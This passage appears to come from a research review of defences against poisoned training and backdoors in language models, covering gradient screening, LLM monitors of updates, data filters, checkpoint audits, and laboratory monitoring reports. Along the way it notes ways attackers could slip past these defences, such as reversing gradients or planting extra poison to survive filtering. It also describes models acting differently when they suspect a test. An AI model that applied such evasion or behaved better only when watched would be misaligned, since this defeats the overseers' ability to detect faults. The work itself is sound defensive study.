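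Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks that escape detection do little harm. They prove that if fewer than half the workers at each stage are malicious, training still converges to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and that the size of this neighbourhood is proportional to the threshold τ. The proof assumes a fixed threshold and a simpler optimiser than the one they used in practice. In the experiments, the four attacks that went entirely undetected raised the model's perplexity by about 8% to 19%, which is mild compared with a collapsed run but still a meaningful loss.

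An honest majority in every stage is also harder to ensure than the experiments suggest, because the researchers spread the attackers evenly across the attacked stages. If a quarter of the 128 workers were malicious and the project assigned workers to 16 stages at random, at least one stage would lack an honest majority more than 80% of the time. By the bound in *SENTINEL*, the project would need 47 workers per stage, or 752 in total, to be 95% sure that every stage had an honest majority.

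The researchers also tested attackers who tracked the same running average and drifted away from it. SENTINEL caught all of them without a false alarm. But these attackers were trying to ruin the training run, and their attack doubled the loss when unchecked. Someone who had read the results could reverse the gradients instead.

*SENTINEL* does not cover backdoors, and its proof does not rule them out. A backdoor barely changes the loss on ordinary text, so a backdoored model can be very close to a stationary point. The method also does not check the weight gradients that workers at the same stage average together. A project would need a rule such as Krum for those, and combining the two worked about as well as SENTINEL alone.

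Projects that pay participants for their contributions have to detect idleness as well as sabotage. A worker who sends zeros saves computation, and SENTINEL banned such workers after about six steps. Having a second worker repeat every calculation would catch all of these attacks but would halve the training speed. A verifier needs no graphics processor and costs about $0.15 an hour to rent, compared with $1.21 for a worker.

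### The price of reading every step

In *FedReason*, each call to a language model to examine an update's statistics cost $0.13 and took 41 seconds. At one call per step, a run of a million steps would cost roughly $130,000 to screen and take roughly 475 days if the calls ran one after another.

The delay is a more serious obstacle than the fee. Dolatabadi and colleagues cite a cost of $4 million for training GPT-3, which came out in 2020, and a laboratory could easily add 3% to a budget of that size. But the delay means the laboratory can't hold each training step until the review is finished. If reviews ran alongside training instead, training would have moved on by the time of an alarm, and the laboratory would have to return to an earlier copy of the weights.

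The fee would stay about the same for a model thousands of times larger than *FedReason*'s image classifier, but the same short printouts would have to summarise far more weights. The gradient of a batch with one poisoned sequence in 2,000 might also contain nothing worth reporting.

False alarms would be unmanageable in any case. Egler and colleagues' agent achieved 56% detection at a 1% false positive rate on whole fine-tuning jobs. If the monitor did as well on single steps, and 250 of the million steps contained poison, it would raise about 140 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones.

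### Larger units to inspect

A laboratory can inspect text before training on it, when a document is still easy to discard. *FedReason* lists a price of $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so using it to read a dataset of 5 trillion tokens would cost $20 million. Running a simple filter first and sending the model only the suspicious documents would cost much less.

Anthropic has used such a filter for a different purpose, to find cases in which Claude had reached real systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then read the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. If a filter flagged the same 1.9% of a pretraining dataset, reading that portion would cost about $380,000.

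Some of those transcripts came from reinforcement learning, in which a model is updated based on its own attempts at tasks and the scores they receive. Similar scans could therefore look for manipulated rewards, for instance by flagging high scores for work that a reader would call harmful. But poisoned documents may be harder to search for, because they may have no obvious feature in common, whereas Anthropic knew what signs of internet access look like. An earlier, narrower search had also relied on an agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed the set containing one of the four incidents.

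An imperfect data filter can still stop a poisoning attack. Removing 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which was too few in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. The attacker could plant 625 so that 250 survive, so the filter makes the attack more work but doesn't rule it out. For fine-tuning data, which often comes from outside contractors, it may help to limit how many examples any one contributor can add. A percentage limit would be a mistake, because the number of examples an attacker could plant would grow with the dataset while the number needed stays about the same.

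A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the laboratory saves during training. Giving each of 100 checkpoints ten agent audits and a review would cost about $1,100 at the price of Egler and colleagues' basic tools, but the audits would have difficulty finding a trigger. Egler and colleagues' agent could often read the trigger in the customer's data, whereas in a pretraining run it may appear in only a few hundred of many millions of documents. Comparing activations between checkpoints is also unlikely to help. Minder and colleagues found that adding an equal amount of unrelated text largely hid the traces of fine-tuning, and the 13-billion-weight model's training data contained about 600,000 times as much clean text as poison.

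Checkpoints are more useful once someone has found a backdoor. The laboratory can test the middle checkpoint, then keep halving the remaining range. About seven tests are enough to find the first of 100 checkpoints that responds to the trigger. The laboratory can then return to the previous checkpoint, although it will already have absorbed some of the poison. Saved weights also help check on insiders. A second team could rerun the training between two checkpoints on the recorded data and compare the result with the saved weights, allowing for rounding error. This would expose a direct edit to the weights in that interval, but not poison in the data.

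**Finished fine-tunes.** After pretraining, a frontier model goes through further rounds of training on smaller datasets. These rounds most resemble the jobs on which researchers have tested language model monitors, and the laboratory has everything an auditor could want, including the data and the model from before and after. It can also study how the two versions of the model differ internally. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an approach from OpenAI that uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The approach first selects the features whose activity differs most before and after a problematic fine-tuning. Like most such work, it begins with a model the researchers already know is faulty.

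### What laboratories say they do

Most of the monitoring that laboratories describe examines a model's behavior rather than the training updates that produced it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

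OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. The bottom layer consists of classifiers that run on a model's activations. Above it are a language model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally human responders. Like a statistical screen followed by an auditing agent, this layering saves effort, but the system checks the behaviour of running agents and would not stop a poisoned update from entering the model.

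Monitoring behaviour in deployment has one advantage over screening updates, because the monitor receives the trigger when the attacker uses it, whereas a screen has to find the backdoor without knowing the trigger. The monitor still has to recognise the harm in time to stop it, which is feasible if the model starts deleting files but much harder if the backdoor makes it write subtly flawed code.

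Anthropic hopes to catch problems earlier by reading models' activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company needs such methods to catch misbehaviour in both training and deployment. The need is growing because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports this about Claude Mythos 5.2 and notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

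Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to addressing poisoned training, and rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. The safeguards it describes include protection of the model weights, review of code changes, sandboxing in training and evaluations, and automated monitoring of transcripts from both. Code review and weight security are the most relevant to insider threats because they limit who can alter a run unnoticed.

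In the report, Anthropic also considers whether a model could have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. It judges this "somewhat unlikely" based on the training process and "unlikely" based on the assessment of the resulting model. Anthropic puts slightly more confidence in auditing the model than in examining how it was made, which is reasonable given how little anyone can learn from individual updates. But these judgements concern pervasive misalignment, whereas a backdoor depends on context. The report's limitations include context-dependent forms of misalignment that may be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect".

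In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents, not any sign of poisoning.

A further weakness of auditing finished models is that the model may recognise the test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a language model judged whether Mythos had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), it was judged to have done so in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a model behaves better when it thinks it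 is being tested, the belief that it is in real use works much like a trigger, and an auditor who cannot create that belief will not see the worse behaviour.
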